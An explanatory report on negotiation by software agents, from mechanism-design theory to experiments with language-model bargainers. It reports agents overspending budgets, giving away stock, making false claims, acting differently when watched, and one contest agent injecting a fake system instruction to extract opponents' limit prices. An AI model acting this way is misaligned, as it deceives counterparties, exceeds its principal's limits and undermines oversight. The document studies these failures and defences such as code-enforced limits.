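An agent can also declare tasks that don't exist. Suppose both agents have letters for the same two addresses, one 1 unit along a road from the post office and the other 2 units along a different road. Each would walk 6 units alone, including the return trip. If they can only divide the letters, they toss a coin for the shorter road, and each expects to walk 3. But agent 1 can claim to have another letter for a place 3 units beyond the nearer address. Agent 2 would then have to walk 8 to serve that road, more than the 6 it would walk alone, so agent 1 gets that road and walks only 2.

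Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this invented letter a phantom task. A weighted coin makes inventing it counterproductive. Agent 1 claims a cost of 12, so it does everything with probability (12 + 12 − 6) / 24 = 3/4. Its expected walk is 3/4 × 6 = 4.5 instead of 3. In the remaining quarter of cases, agent 2 asks for the phantom letter and discovers that it doesn't exist, so the designer can also impose a penalty.

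A decoy task is an invented task that the liar can produce on demand. For example, an agent can claim to have a letter to deliver, then quickly write one if the other agent asks for it. Penalties for lying don't help, because the other agent can't discover the lie. A decoy can benefit the liar even when the agents use a weighted coin to decide who does the tasks.

In one example, agent 1 would walk a distance of 6 to deliver its own letters, agent 2 would walk 4 to deliver its own, and a single agent delivering all of them would walk 7. If both are honest, agent 1 delivers all the letters with probability 9/14 and expects to walk 4.5. If it instead invents a letter for an address that it would pass on its own round, the round it declares is still 6, but the address is out of the way on the combined trip, which now appears to be 9. Agent 1's probability of delivering everything falls to 11/18.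 When it does make the trip, it skips the invented address and walks 7, so its expected walk falls to 4.28. Agent 2's rises from 2.5 to 3.5.

Agent 1 can do this without knowing which letters agent 2 has. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that an agent can always construct a decoy that may help it and can't harm it, even if it knows only that its own tasks take more work than the other agent's.

### When honesty is the best strategy

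Whether an agent gains by lying depends on how the costs of tasks combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three kinds of domain, each a special case of the one before.

A domain is subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately:

c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y).

Here X ∪ Y means all the tasks in either set. The postmen's domain is subadditive because an agent can always finish one round, return to the post office and start the other. It would not be subadditive if postmen did not have to return to the post office after their last delivery. Two addresses 1 unit from the post office in opposite directions would then take 1 unit of travel each if visited separately, but 3 units if visited in one trip.

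A domain is concave if extra tasks never add more to a large set of tasks than to a smaller set within it. If X is part of Y, then for any extra tasks Z,

c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X).

Database searches are concave because an agent that has already run more searches is more likely to have some of the results it needs. Letter delivery is also concave if the road network has no loops. The decoy example violates the condition because the invented address adds nothing to agent 1's own round but adds 2 to the combined trip.

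A domain is modular if two sets of tasks save effort only through the tasks they share:

c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y),

where X ∩ Y means the tasks in both sets. The example from 1993 is faxes, where the only cost is a fixed charge for connecting to each destination. Buying data from sources that each charge a flat fee has the same structure.

The table shows when lying can benefit an agent. In a fixed division, each agent gets a set list of tasks. With an all-or-nothing coin, a toss decides which agent does all the tasks. With a general coin, the agents may first sort the tasks into two lists and then toss to decide who does which list.

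| Domain | Deal | Hiding a task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | fixed division | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Subadditive | all-or-nothing coin | never pays | never pays with a penalty | can pay |
| Subadditive | general coin | can pay | never pays with a penalty | can pay |
| Concave | fixed division | can pay | can pay | can pay |
| Concave | all-or-nothing coin | never pays | never pays | never pays |
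| Concave | general coin | can pay | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | fixed division | can pay | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | all-or-nothing coin | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| Modular | general coin | can pay | never pays | never pays |

Tossing a coin for two lists of letters allows more deals than tossing for everything, and a liar may gain from one of the extra deals. In an example where roads lead out from the post office like spokes, an agent saves 4 units if it is honest. If it hides a letter, it can save 4.5 units when the agents toss for two lists, but only 3.83 when they toss for everything.

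Designers who know that their domain is concave can therefore adopt all-or-nothing deals and advise every company to program its agents to be honest. The guarantee holds for two agents who care only about their average cost, provided that an outside party enforces the deal. All-or-nothing deals also give all the work to one agent, which may be unacceptable if the letters are urgent.

### Why some worthwhile sales will fail

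The dataset sale isn't a task-oriented domain, since the buyer's agent can't clean the data itself and pays with money. The difficulty here is that both sides have private values. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that, under broad conditions, no protocol for one buyer and one seller can meet all four of these requirements:

- Each agent does best by being honest if the other is honest.
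- Neither agent expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own value or cost.
- No outsider contributes money.
- The sale goes ahead whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost.

They didn't need to examine every possible way of haggling, because agents who report their true values to a broker can reach any outcome that another form of bargaining can. Take any bargaining game in which both agents have settled on their best strategies. A broker could ask each agent for its true value and then play that agent's strategy on its behalf. If an agent could gain by lying to the broker, it could also have gained by playing the original game differently, so its strategy wouldn't have been its best.

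Extending the second-price idea to both sides leaves a shortfall. To keep the buyer's agent honest, the price it pays shouldn't depend on its own report, so it pays the seller's declared cost, 60. For the same reason, the seller's agent receives the buyer's declared value, 100. Neither agent then has a reason to lie, but someone has to contribute the missing 40, which is the whole gain from the sale.

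Myerson and Satterthwaite work out the loss for a case in which the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected gain from trades in which the gap between them is at least t is

∫ g(1 − g) dg from t to 1 = 1/6 − t²/2 + t³/3.

If every worthwhile trade took place, t would be 0 and the expected gain would be 1/6, but the expected subsidy required would also be 1/6. Without a subsidy, the best possible protocol produces a trade only if the gap is at least 1/4, which gives an expected gain of 9/64, or 84% of the maximum. It loses the 44% of worthwhile trades with the smallest gains.

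A simple protocol reaches this limit. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found that, in this uniform case, there are stable strategies in which the seller asks for two thirds of its cost plus 1/4 and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 1/12. On a scale of 0 to 100, a seller with a cost of 60 asks for 65 and a buyer with a value of 100 offers 75, so they trade at 70. If careful work were worth only 80 to the buyer, it would offer 61.67 and there would be no sale, although both could have gained from a price of 70.

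The theorem requires the possible values and costs to vary continuously over ranges that overlap. If everyone knows that careful cleaning costs at most 75 and is worth at least 90 to any buyer, the marketplace can fix a price of 80, and every sale will go through. Even when the ranges overlap, a fixed price is worth considering. In the uniform case, a price of 1/2 gives an expected gain of 1/8, which is 75% of the maximum, and gives the agents no reason to lie. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that some fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

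The theorem also assumes that an extra unit of money is worth the same to an agent however much it has. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that fully efficient trade between two parties can be possible without this assumption. It also notes that several economists have proved that trade approaches full efficiency as more buyers and sellers compete. A marketplace may therefore gain more by attracting more sellers than by refining its rules for haggling between two agents.

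### Do the assumptions hold for language-model agents?

#### A known domain

An agent can calculate a postman's costs from a map, but the cost of cleaning a dataset depends on the seller's language model, its instructions and how many attempts it needs. The seller's agent may not know that cost in advance. If it expects careful work to cost 60 and the true figure is 80, it can bid honestly, win the job at a price of 75 and lose 5.

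*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) studies auctions for work done by language models in which sellers misjudge their own gains. It proves that honest reporting remains approximately the best strategy, because a seller can gain only a limited amount from a false report, and the smaller the seller's error, the lower that limit. The result is encouraging for auctions, where the designer doesn't have to know the costs. It doesn't help with the table of lies, which is useful only to a designer who knows how costs combine.

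Designers often also need to know how likely different values are, as in the uniform example. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) points out that the field usually assumes this knowledge, and studies a principal that adjusts rewards from round to round. The agents in its model can label data honestly or save effort by reporting a random label. The model still assumes that agents care only about their average reward in the current round, and its definition of truthfulness requires only that honesty be each agent's best choice when the others are honest.

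Language models probably also make decoy tasks easier to create. An agent can write a plausible support request or generate a messy dataset in seconds, so a designer should assume that an agent can produce any task it has invented when asked to show it.

#### Rational agents

Zlotkin and Rosenschein thought game theory would suit programs better than people, since programs have "no emotions, no humor, no fears" and follow a fixed strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two small Llama models in a second-price auction with three bidders, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Both models got the item to the right bidder in all 30 trials. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equalled its true value of 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 8B's did so only once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100.

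The errors did no harm because the next bidder valued the item at only 65. A bid of 75 would have lost to a rival that valued it at 85. Checking only who won would have shown no difference between the models. Albayaydh and Zhao also note that neither the Agent2Agent protocol nor the Model Context Protocol makes honesty worthwhile.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) examined how the presentation of an auction affects bids. Three bidders had private values between $0 and $49. In one version, they submitted sealed bids. In the other, the price rose in small steps and each bidder repeatedly decided whether to stay or leave. Both versions had the same rules for who wins and what they pay. The table shows the average difference between the bid and the true value, in dollars.

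| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

In the sealed auction, the models most often planned to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but here it only lowers the chance of winning. People tend to bid too much instead. An auction with a rising price makes the right choice easier to see, because a bidder that stays until the price reaches its value can't lose money, and one that leaves earlier gets nothing.

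A plain explanation also helped. When the instructions stated that the bid determines whether the agent wins but not what it pays, the average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Spelling out what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to $1.29. Both results narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for all 20 wordings Zhu and colleagues tried. Asking the models to consider what others would bid raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93, and telling them to be risk-averse raised it to $4.71. An owner who tells an agent to be careful with money may therefore make it bid worse, even though the true value is the safest bid.

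Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that make mistakes. They report that more capable models already bid close to their true values, so in a simple auction this problem may largely disappear as owners upgrade. Open-ended bargaining is harder, and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) found that even leading models accept deals that lose them money and fail to walk away when no good deal exists. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit doesn't apply to such agents, because it assumes that nobody takes part at an expected loss. These agents may complete some sales that rational agents would miss, with their owners unknowingly paying the subsidy.

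A wrong report can be a mistake or a lie, and the designer of the rules needs to know which, because better incentives correct only lies. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The experimenters record an agent's confidence in its answer before it learns how the rules reward reports, then ask again under those rules. A control group answers the second question without any incentive, which shows how much reported confidence changes just from asking twice.

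#### No side payments

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's postmen can't pay each other, but many of today's agents can. Suppose the postmen could too, with payments measured in units of walking. If both are honest, one walks the circle and the other pays it 4, so each bears a cost of 4. If agent 1 hides its letter for B, cooperating appears to save 6 + 8 − 8 = 6, and each should get half of that, or 3. Agent 1 then offers to do the walking in return for a payment of 5. It walks 8, delivers the hidden letter on the way and bears a net cost of 3. Agent 1 again gains by lying, because it can now choose who walks instead of leaving that to a coin toss.

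Payments between bidders can also undermine a second-price auction, which protects the buyer only against sellers that act separately. Suppose the buyer's agent will pay up to 100, and two sellers have costs of 60 and 75. If the seller with the higher cost stays out, the other receives 100 instead of 75, and they can share the extra 25.

#### A single encounter

Honest bidding is safe in a single auction, but it may be costly for a seller that expects to bid in later ones. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026), on repeated second-price auctions in data centres, proves that bidding the true value in each round is a dominant strategy if bids in one round don't affect prices in later rounds.

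That condition can fail in the dataset sale. The seller bids 60 and receives 75. If the buyer's agent sees the bid, it can refuse to pay more than 61 next time, and the seller's profit drops from 15 to 1. A seller that foresees this will overstate its cost from the start. To prevent this, the marketplace can tell the buyer's agent the price of 75 without revealing the winning bid. It could also run an auction with a falling price, which would end as soon as the other seller dropped out at 75, so the winner would never have to reveal that it could have gone down to 60.

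## Choosing and limiting the agent that bargains

An auction can make honest bidding the best strategy, but it needs several sellers and a clearly defined job. In many sales, two agents haggle in ordinary language instead. The result may depend on each agent's model, its principal's instructions and the rules of the exchange. A principal can choose only its own agent's model and instructions.

### What a stronger model gains

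Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each spent under ten minutes telling Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how it should bargain. Each then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system, with no set protocol and no human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods.

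Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The participants didn't know this.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Comparing sales of the same item across all four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price, $20.05. In one case, the same person's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

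The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could explain. By then they had seen the results of all four markets and could compare them, but each market left them with a different bundle of goods, and a few dollars are easy to overlook when deciding which goods one wants.

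*The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, describes an earlier simulation of retail sales. Buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than when the agents were equally capable, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. Project Deal also found that weaker agents got worse prices for both buyers and sellers. Its price effects are much larger than 2%, perhaps because used belongings have no list price to limit the haggling. Small changes in price can also mean large changes in profit. In the dataset sale, 2% of the usual price of 80 is 1.6, which is 8% of the seller's profit of 20.

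A model's bargaining strength also depends on its opponent and its role. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chain bargaining, paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max with one another in 1,440 negotiations, varying the type of buyer, who made the first offer and how patient the agents were. It concludes that a model's advantage depends on the pairing rather than the model itself. When GPT-5.2 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got only 37.9% of the gain. In the dataset sale, that share would give the buyer 15.2 out of 40 and raise the price to 84.8. A company that buys data cleaning should therefore compare how models perform as buyers.

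More evidence is coming from a Yale analysis of which of five leading models does best in 15,000 simulated negotiations, and why. The announcement covered in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) does not name the models or the winner.

*PieArena* (2026) found that leading language-model agents can negotiate at the level of MBA students. It also found that models differ in how often they deceive, how accurately they calculate, how well they follow instructions and what reputation they earn, and that these differences don't show in the final deals. A principal that picks a model only by the prices it negotiates could end up with one that lies to sellers or ignores the budget.

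### What instructions change

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set, and the remaining difference of about $1 could be chance. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining didn't pay less either. In Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices traded books through their agents. The company reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected the outcome more than the instructions did.

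The large negotiation contest at MIT seems to point the other way. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. The 451 agents held 180,098 negotiations over the price of a table or a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and separately for dominance (firmness in pushing one's own interests), so an agent could score high on both.

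When failed talks were counted too, warm agents got more for themselves, created more value for the two sides together and left the other agent more satisfied, because they reached more deals. But among contract talks that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more. Dominant agents also got better prices for the chair overall, but their conversations ran longer, and long conversations tended to end without a deal.

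One entrant, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to be ruthless and care only about winning. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to get much for itself, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get as much as it could from the deal. It did well on value for itself, joint value and the other side's satisfaction. The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared before every negotiation by working out its goals, how much each issue mattered and the point at which it should walk away.

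In the dataset sale, a buyer's agent that reaches a deal 90% of the time at a price of 80 gains 18 on average. A tougher agent that gets the price down to 75 must reach a deal 72% of the time to match that. If the buyer can get the data from another seller at 75, a failed negotiation still leaves it with 25, so being tough is less risky. The other side's alternatives matter too. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is cold.

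The contest and Anthropic's experiments conflict less than they seem to. The contest compared prompts, so it didn't measure how much a better model would have gained. Many of those prompts were long and carefully tested, while the instruction in Project Deal was often a remark in a short interview. Project Deal also had only 69 participants, too few to detect a small effect. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written prompts that were better in other ways.

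The older study *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* found that an agent won substantially more often when it acted aggressively or pretended to be desperate. But it tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early versions of Claude, and the result may not hold for current models. For a principal today, the evidence favours paying for a capable model first, then instructing it to prepare rather than to be tough.

The marketplace's rules can limit the value of both. If they fix the price of careful cleaning at 80, a buyer with a weak model pays the same as a buyer with a strong one. But the rules can't make a weak agent choose the right seller or describe the job properly.

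### How bargaining agents fail

Agents can overspend. In an example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to pay $500 for an iPhone that usually cost $1,000. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought the phone, going $400 over budget.

They also accept deals that are worse than their fallback, though the rate varies widely. All 1,440 supply-chain negotiations ended in agreement, and the study classes only three of the deals as irrational. Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three, and in 480 negotiations overall. This looks much better than the results of the bilateral trade experiments described earlier, in which even leading models accepted losses and failed to walk away when no good deal existed. Both results could be right if nearly every supply-chain negotiation had a worthwhile deal available, because an agent that never walks away would then seldom have accepted a bad one.

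Some agents are too agreeable. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an agent running a shop in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A seller's agent with the same weakness might accept 40 to clean the dataset carefully, and lose 20, because the buyer's agent described a tight budget.

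An agent can also reveal its limit price, the worst price it would accept. The contest entrant "Inject+Voss" sent opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their opening offer, a middle offer, and their best and final offer, and assured them that it would not see the answer. If an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed, the entrant asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" If a buyer's agent reveals in this way that it would pay 90 for the cleaning, the seller's agent can hold out for 90, and the buyer gains 10 instead of 20.

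"Inject+Voss" was among the best at claiming value, but its overall ranking suffered because it was in the bottom 12% for its opponents' satisfaction. A seller that expects to meet the buyer only once isn't penalized in this way for leaving the buyer dissatisfied.

Finally, agents can act on or state false things about their principals. One employee in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another agent, while arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, claimed to have just moved into a new home. That false claim did no harm, but a buyer's agent that falsely claims ten more datasets will need cleaning next month may win a discount that the seller will later want back.

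### Enforcing a price limit outside the model

An instruction such as "do not pay more than 90" is only part of the text the model responds to, so the seller's agent may be able to argue the model out of following it. Argument can't change a limit enforced by ordinary code. The model proposes a deal, the code compares the price with the limit, and only the code can send an acceptance.

The right limit is usually below the value of the work. Rearranging the earlier rule for paying in advance gives

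limit = 100p − fallback,

where p is the probability of careful work. For a seller with a p of 0.9 and no rival, the limit is 90. A guaranteed offer of 75 from another seller lowers it to 65. The code has to recalculate when the rival leaves the market, or the agent will keep rejecting reasonable offers.

Code has to check the price against the principal's limit before the agent agrees to it. A spending limit on a payment card or digital wallet only blocks the payment, so if the agent has already agreed to too high a price, the principal has to break the agreement or argue about whether it is binding. The code should also add up all payments for a job, because otherwise a seller can quote a price under the limit and later add a rush fee that takes the total over it. The marketplace can help by counting only offers entered in a separate price field, whatever the agents write to each other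 in conversation.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) used controls of this kind in a tournament of language models and conventional bargaining programs. The language models received their exact limits in the prompt, but code also checked that every agent's moves were legal and that its offers did not go backwards. A model had 90 seconds to answer and a few retries before it forfeited the day's negotiation. A buyer's agent needs a similar rule for when its model fails to answer, and making no deal is usually the safest default.

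A limit prevents only the worst results. An agent with a limit of 90 can still pay 89 to a seller that would have accepted 65.

### What to tell the agent

The principal can keep the limit of 90 in the code and give the model only a target of 70, so that the model can't reveal the limit. The code must not leak it either. If the seller's agent can ask whether the buyer would accept 80, and then 90 or 70 depending on the answer, it needs at most six questions to find any whole-number limit between 60 and 100. The buyer's agent should therefore respond only to offers that bind the seller, and should sometimes refuse or counter an offer within its limit.

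An agent can also know too little about its principal. In Project Swap, each participant ranked ten books, and their agent predicted the ranking after a five-minute chat. The agents put 61% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it also found that the agents traded well with the information they had, and that the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their principals.

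In the dataset sale, the buyer's agent needs to know which columns matter, what counts as a duplicate and when the data must arrive. Some of this is worth sharing with the seller. Suppose delivery in two days instead of a week is worth an extra 10 to the buyer and costs the seller 4 more. If the buyer's agent asks for faster delivery, the two sides can agree to it for an extra 7, and each gains 3. The buyer's agent doesn't have to reveal that speed is worth 10, and doing so would only encourage the seller's agent to ask for 10.

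### When a person should approve the deal

In Project Deal, agents closed deals without anyone approving them first. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should operate this way in the real world. PYMNTS reports that companies already using negotiating agents are still working out how much authority to give them.

Requiring the principal's approval is worthwhile if the losses it prevents exceed the value of the time spent checking. Suppose the time the principal takes to look at a deal is worth 5, and the check saves the whole price of 80 whenever the principal finds that the agent has picked a careless seller. Checking every deal is then worthwhile if this happens more than once in 16 deals. For a job ten times as large, it need only happen more than once in 160. Most ordinary jobs can therefore go through automatically, while large ones deserve a look even if the agent seldom makes mistakes.

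With a limit of 90 for a trusted seller, the buyer might divide the cases like this:

| Proposed deal | Response |
|---|---|
| 78, trusted seller, usual terms | code accepts |
| 88, trusted seller, usual terms | principal decides |
| 70, but the seller may keep a copy of the raw data | principal decides |
| 70 in advance to an unknown seller | principal decides |
| 95, any seller | code refuses |

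A person will probably notice the second snowboard or the clause about raw data. Poor prices are harder to spot, as the fairness ratings in Project Deal suggest, so the request for approval should include the last few prices paid for similar work and any competing offer. The agent should also tell the seller that the deal is provisional, because otherwise the seller may turn away another customer before the principal rejects the deal.

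A principal who watches a few negotiations before letting an agent make deals without approval may get the wrong impression of it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) examines how the user's presence changes an agent's behaviour in negotiation. The principal should judge the agent on records of deals it made alone.

### When a calculating agent is enough

If price is the only open question, a short program may bargain better than a language model. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and specially built Bayesian agents in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents, which calculate with probabilities and update them as they learn more, gained the most, with aggressive offers that other players often rejected. People and language models gained similar amounts overall but used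 different trading strategies.

A single take-it-or-leave-it offer shows why frequent rejection can be profitable. Suppose the buyer's agent doesn't know the seller's cost of careful work but thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 80. If the agent offers x, within that range, the seller accepts with probability (x − 40)/40, so the buyer's expected gain is

(100 − x)(x − 40)/40.

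The buyer's average gain is highest at x = 70, where the seller accepts three times out of four and the buyer gains 22.5 on average. An offer of 80 would always be accepted but would earn the buyer only 20. An agreeable agent will tend to offer 80, while a program that maximises average gain will offer 70.

At 80, the average joint gain is 40. At 70, it falls to 33.75 because a quarter of the sales don't happen, and the seller's average profit falls from 20 to 11.25. The formula's accuracy also depends on the assumed range of costs.

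An agent that only calculates can't answer a seller who asks whether two customers with the same address are duplicates. For a job like this, the designer can let a language model settle the specification and have ordinary code choose the prices. When the terms are standard and only the price varies, as with the hundredth dataset from the same source, the code alone may be enough.

### Do better agents create gains or only take them?

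If companies that can afford the best models pay less and charge more, everyone else will be poorer, and Project Deal suggests that the people who lose out may not notice. A change in price only transfers money between buyer and seller. If a stronger agent for the seller raises the price of the cleaning from 80 to 90, the seller gains 10, the buyer loses 10 and the joint gain is still 40. Joint gains rise only if the agents make worthwhile deals that would otherwise have failed, or find better terms, such as the faster delivery.

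The two extra deals per Opus user may not be gains of this kind. Each item could sell only once in each market, so an Opus agent may have taken deals that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made. The totals give no sign that stronger models increased trade. The market that counted, where every agent ran on Opus, produced 186 deals, while the other three, one of which was also all Opus, averaged 199. Differences this small could be chance, and counting deals doesn't measure how much people valued the goods.

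The MIT contest offers better evidence that skill can benefit both sides. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations also ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value. It reasoned through its position in advance and hid that reasoning from its opponents. Those opponents were the second most satisfied in the contest. Other agents gave these satisfaction ratings, but in a separate check such ratings correlated fairly well with people's (0.58, where 1 is a perfect match). In rental and job contracts, negotiators can trade several issues against each other, which allows joint gains that aren't available in a sale where only the price is negotiated.

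Preparation may also narrow the gap between strong and weak agents. *PieArena* found that scaffolding, extra structure around the model to guide its reasoning, greatly improved weaker and mid-level models but helped the leading ones less. A small company that runs a cheaper model could use scaffolding to make up some of the difference in performance.

The fairness objection therefore holds for haggling over price, where there is good evidence that stronger agents shift money from one side to the other but only weak evidence that they lead to more trade. A marketplace that wants to protect customers with weaker agents can fix prices for standard jobs, or show both sides what similar work has recently cost. Helping agents learn what their principals want might add more to the total value of trades. In the dataset sale, the buyer could lose 10 to a better haggler, but it could lose the full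 100 that the work was worth through a misunderstanding about which columns matter.

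## Handling persuasion, threats and offers from other agents

Ordinary code can stop a buyer's agent from paying too much, but it doesn't control what the agent comes to believe during a conversation with a seller's agent. The seller's agent can only send messages, which the buyer's agent doesn't have to obey. These messages help the seller when they change what the buyer's agent believes, wants, or expects to happen if it refuses.

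Sycara (1990), in *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation*, treated persuasion as the core of negotiation. Her program PERSUADER modelled how arguments change what negotiators believe and do in labour disputes. Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, developed a formal logic for agents that argue. Each agent has beliefs, desires, goals and intentions, and an argument is an attempt to change another agent's intentions.

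In this logic, an agent evaluates a message before letting it change its mind. Even a plain statement of fact becomes a belief only if the receiver decides to accept it, because the sender may be lying. Kraus and her co-authors give the example of two robots on Mars. One asks the other to dig for a mineral, and the other refuses. The first can then threaten to break the other's antenna, or promise to help move its equipment the next day. Before giving in to the threat, the second robot should consider how much it needs the antenna and how credible the first robot is.

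### Six kinds of argument

Kraus and colleagues took six types of argument from research on human negotiation. The table gives an example message of each type for the dataset sale.

| Argument | Sender | Message | What would make it credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | seller | "Pay by Friday or I won't take your next job." | Other customers are waiting, so refusing the job would cost the seller little |
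| Promised reward | buyer | "Do this one for 70 and you'll get the next three datasets." | The buyer places a binding order for the three |
| Past promise | buyer | "You promised last month to redo any faulty file." | Both sides have a record of the promise |
| Precedent | buyer | "You say two days is impossible, but you did it in March." | The delivery record shows the date |
| Common practice | seller | "My other customers pay half in advance." | The buyer can identify those customers and ask them |
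| Self-interest | seller | "If I standardise the dates too, next month's file will merge without errors." | The buyer can test this on a few rows |

Reminding someone of a promise works, according to Kraus, because people dislike being inconsistent and because an agent that expects to deal with others again wants them to keep believing it. Only the second reason clearly applies to software. Precedents and appeals to self-interest are useful with an agent with limited reasoning ability, because they point out something it could have worked out for itself but may have missed.

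Kraus also cites research showing that people find individual examples much more persuasive than statistics, but a buyer's agent should not weigh evidence this way. If a seller has done 95 good jobs and five bad ones, the beta formula gives it a score of 0.94. One more bad job lowers the score to 0.93, no matter how vividly a competitor describes that job.

To choose an argument, an agent needs to know what the other agent cares about. A threat works only if it endangers a goal that is important to the agent being threatened. If a buyer's agent explains why it can't miss Friday's deadline, it tells the seller's agent what to threaten.

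### Empty threats and real ones

Carrying out a threat often hurts the agent that made it. Suppose the only seller's agent announces that it will refuse any price below 99. If the buyer's agent believes this and pays 99, the seller never has to carry out the threat. This is an equilibrium, because neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone, but Kraus calls equilibria that rest on such threats absurd. If the buyer's agent instead makes a final offer of 80, the seller gains 20 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so a rational seller accepts.

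Game theorists rule out these threats by requiring that each strategy remain the best choice at every stage of the negotiation, whatever has happened before. They call this subgame perfect equilibrium. The buyer's agent can apply the same test by asking what the seller would gain from carrying out the threat after a refusal. The seller can sometimes gain from its reputation. If later customers hear that it turned down 80, and two of them pay 90 as a result, it recovers the 20 it gave up. A hostile agent may also carry out the threat because it benefits from the buyer's loss.

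Suppose the seller's agent demands an extra 10 and threatens to post a false complaint that would cost the buyer 30 in future business. If it would carry out the threat with probability q, refusing costs the buyer 30q on average, so in a single encounter paying is cheaper when q is more than 1/3. But the seller's agent can repeat the threat, and after three payments the buyer has lost as much as the complaint would have cost. If sellers know that the buyer always refuses, self-interested ones have little reason to threaten it, though the buyer must still accept losing the 30 when a seller carries out a threat.

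Designers of language-model agents have to write a policy for responding to threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), the default instructions tell an agent to give in to threats that are both severe and credible and to ignore the rest. One threat it should ignore comes from a protester who says he will stop watering his own houseplants unless a manufacturer drops a product.

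Surrogate goals are meant to limit the harm when someone carries out a threat. An agent with a surrogate goal treats a harmless event as if it were as bad as a real loss. For example, a buyer's agent could respond to a threat to delete a worthless test file exactly as it would to a threat to delete the raw data. An extortionist can then get just as much by threatening the test file, and if the agent refuses and the extortionist deletes it, the buyer loses nothing that matters. This works only if the extortionist knows about the surrogate goal and the goal doesn't make the agent give in more often.

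### What talk can convey when nobody can check it

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the receiver can't verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such messages can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and their interests differ.

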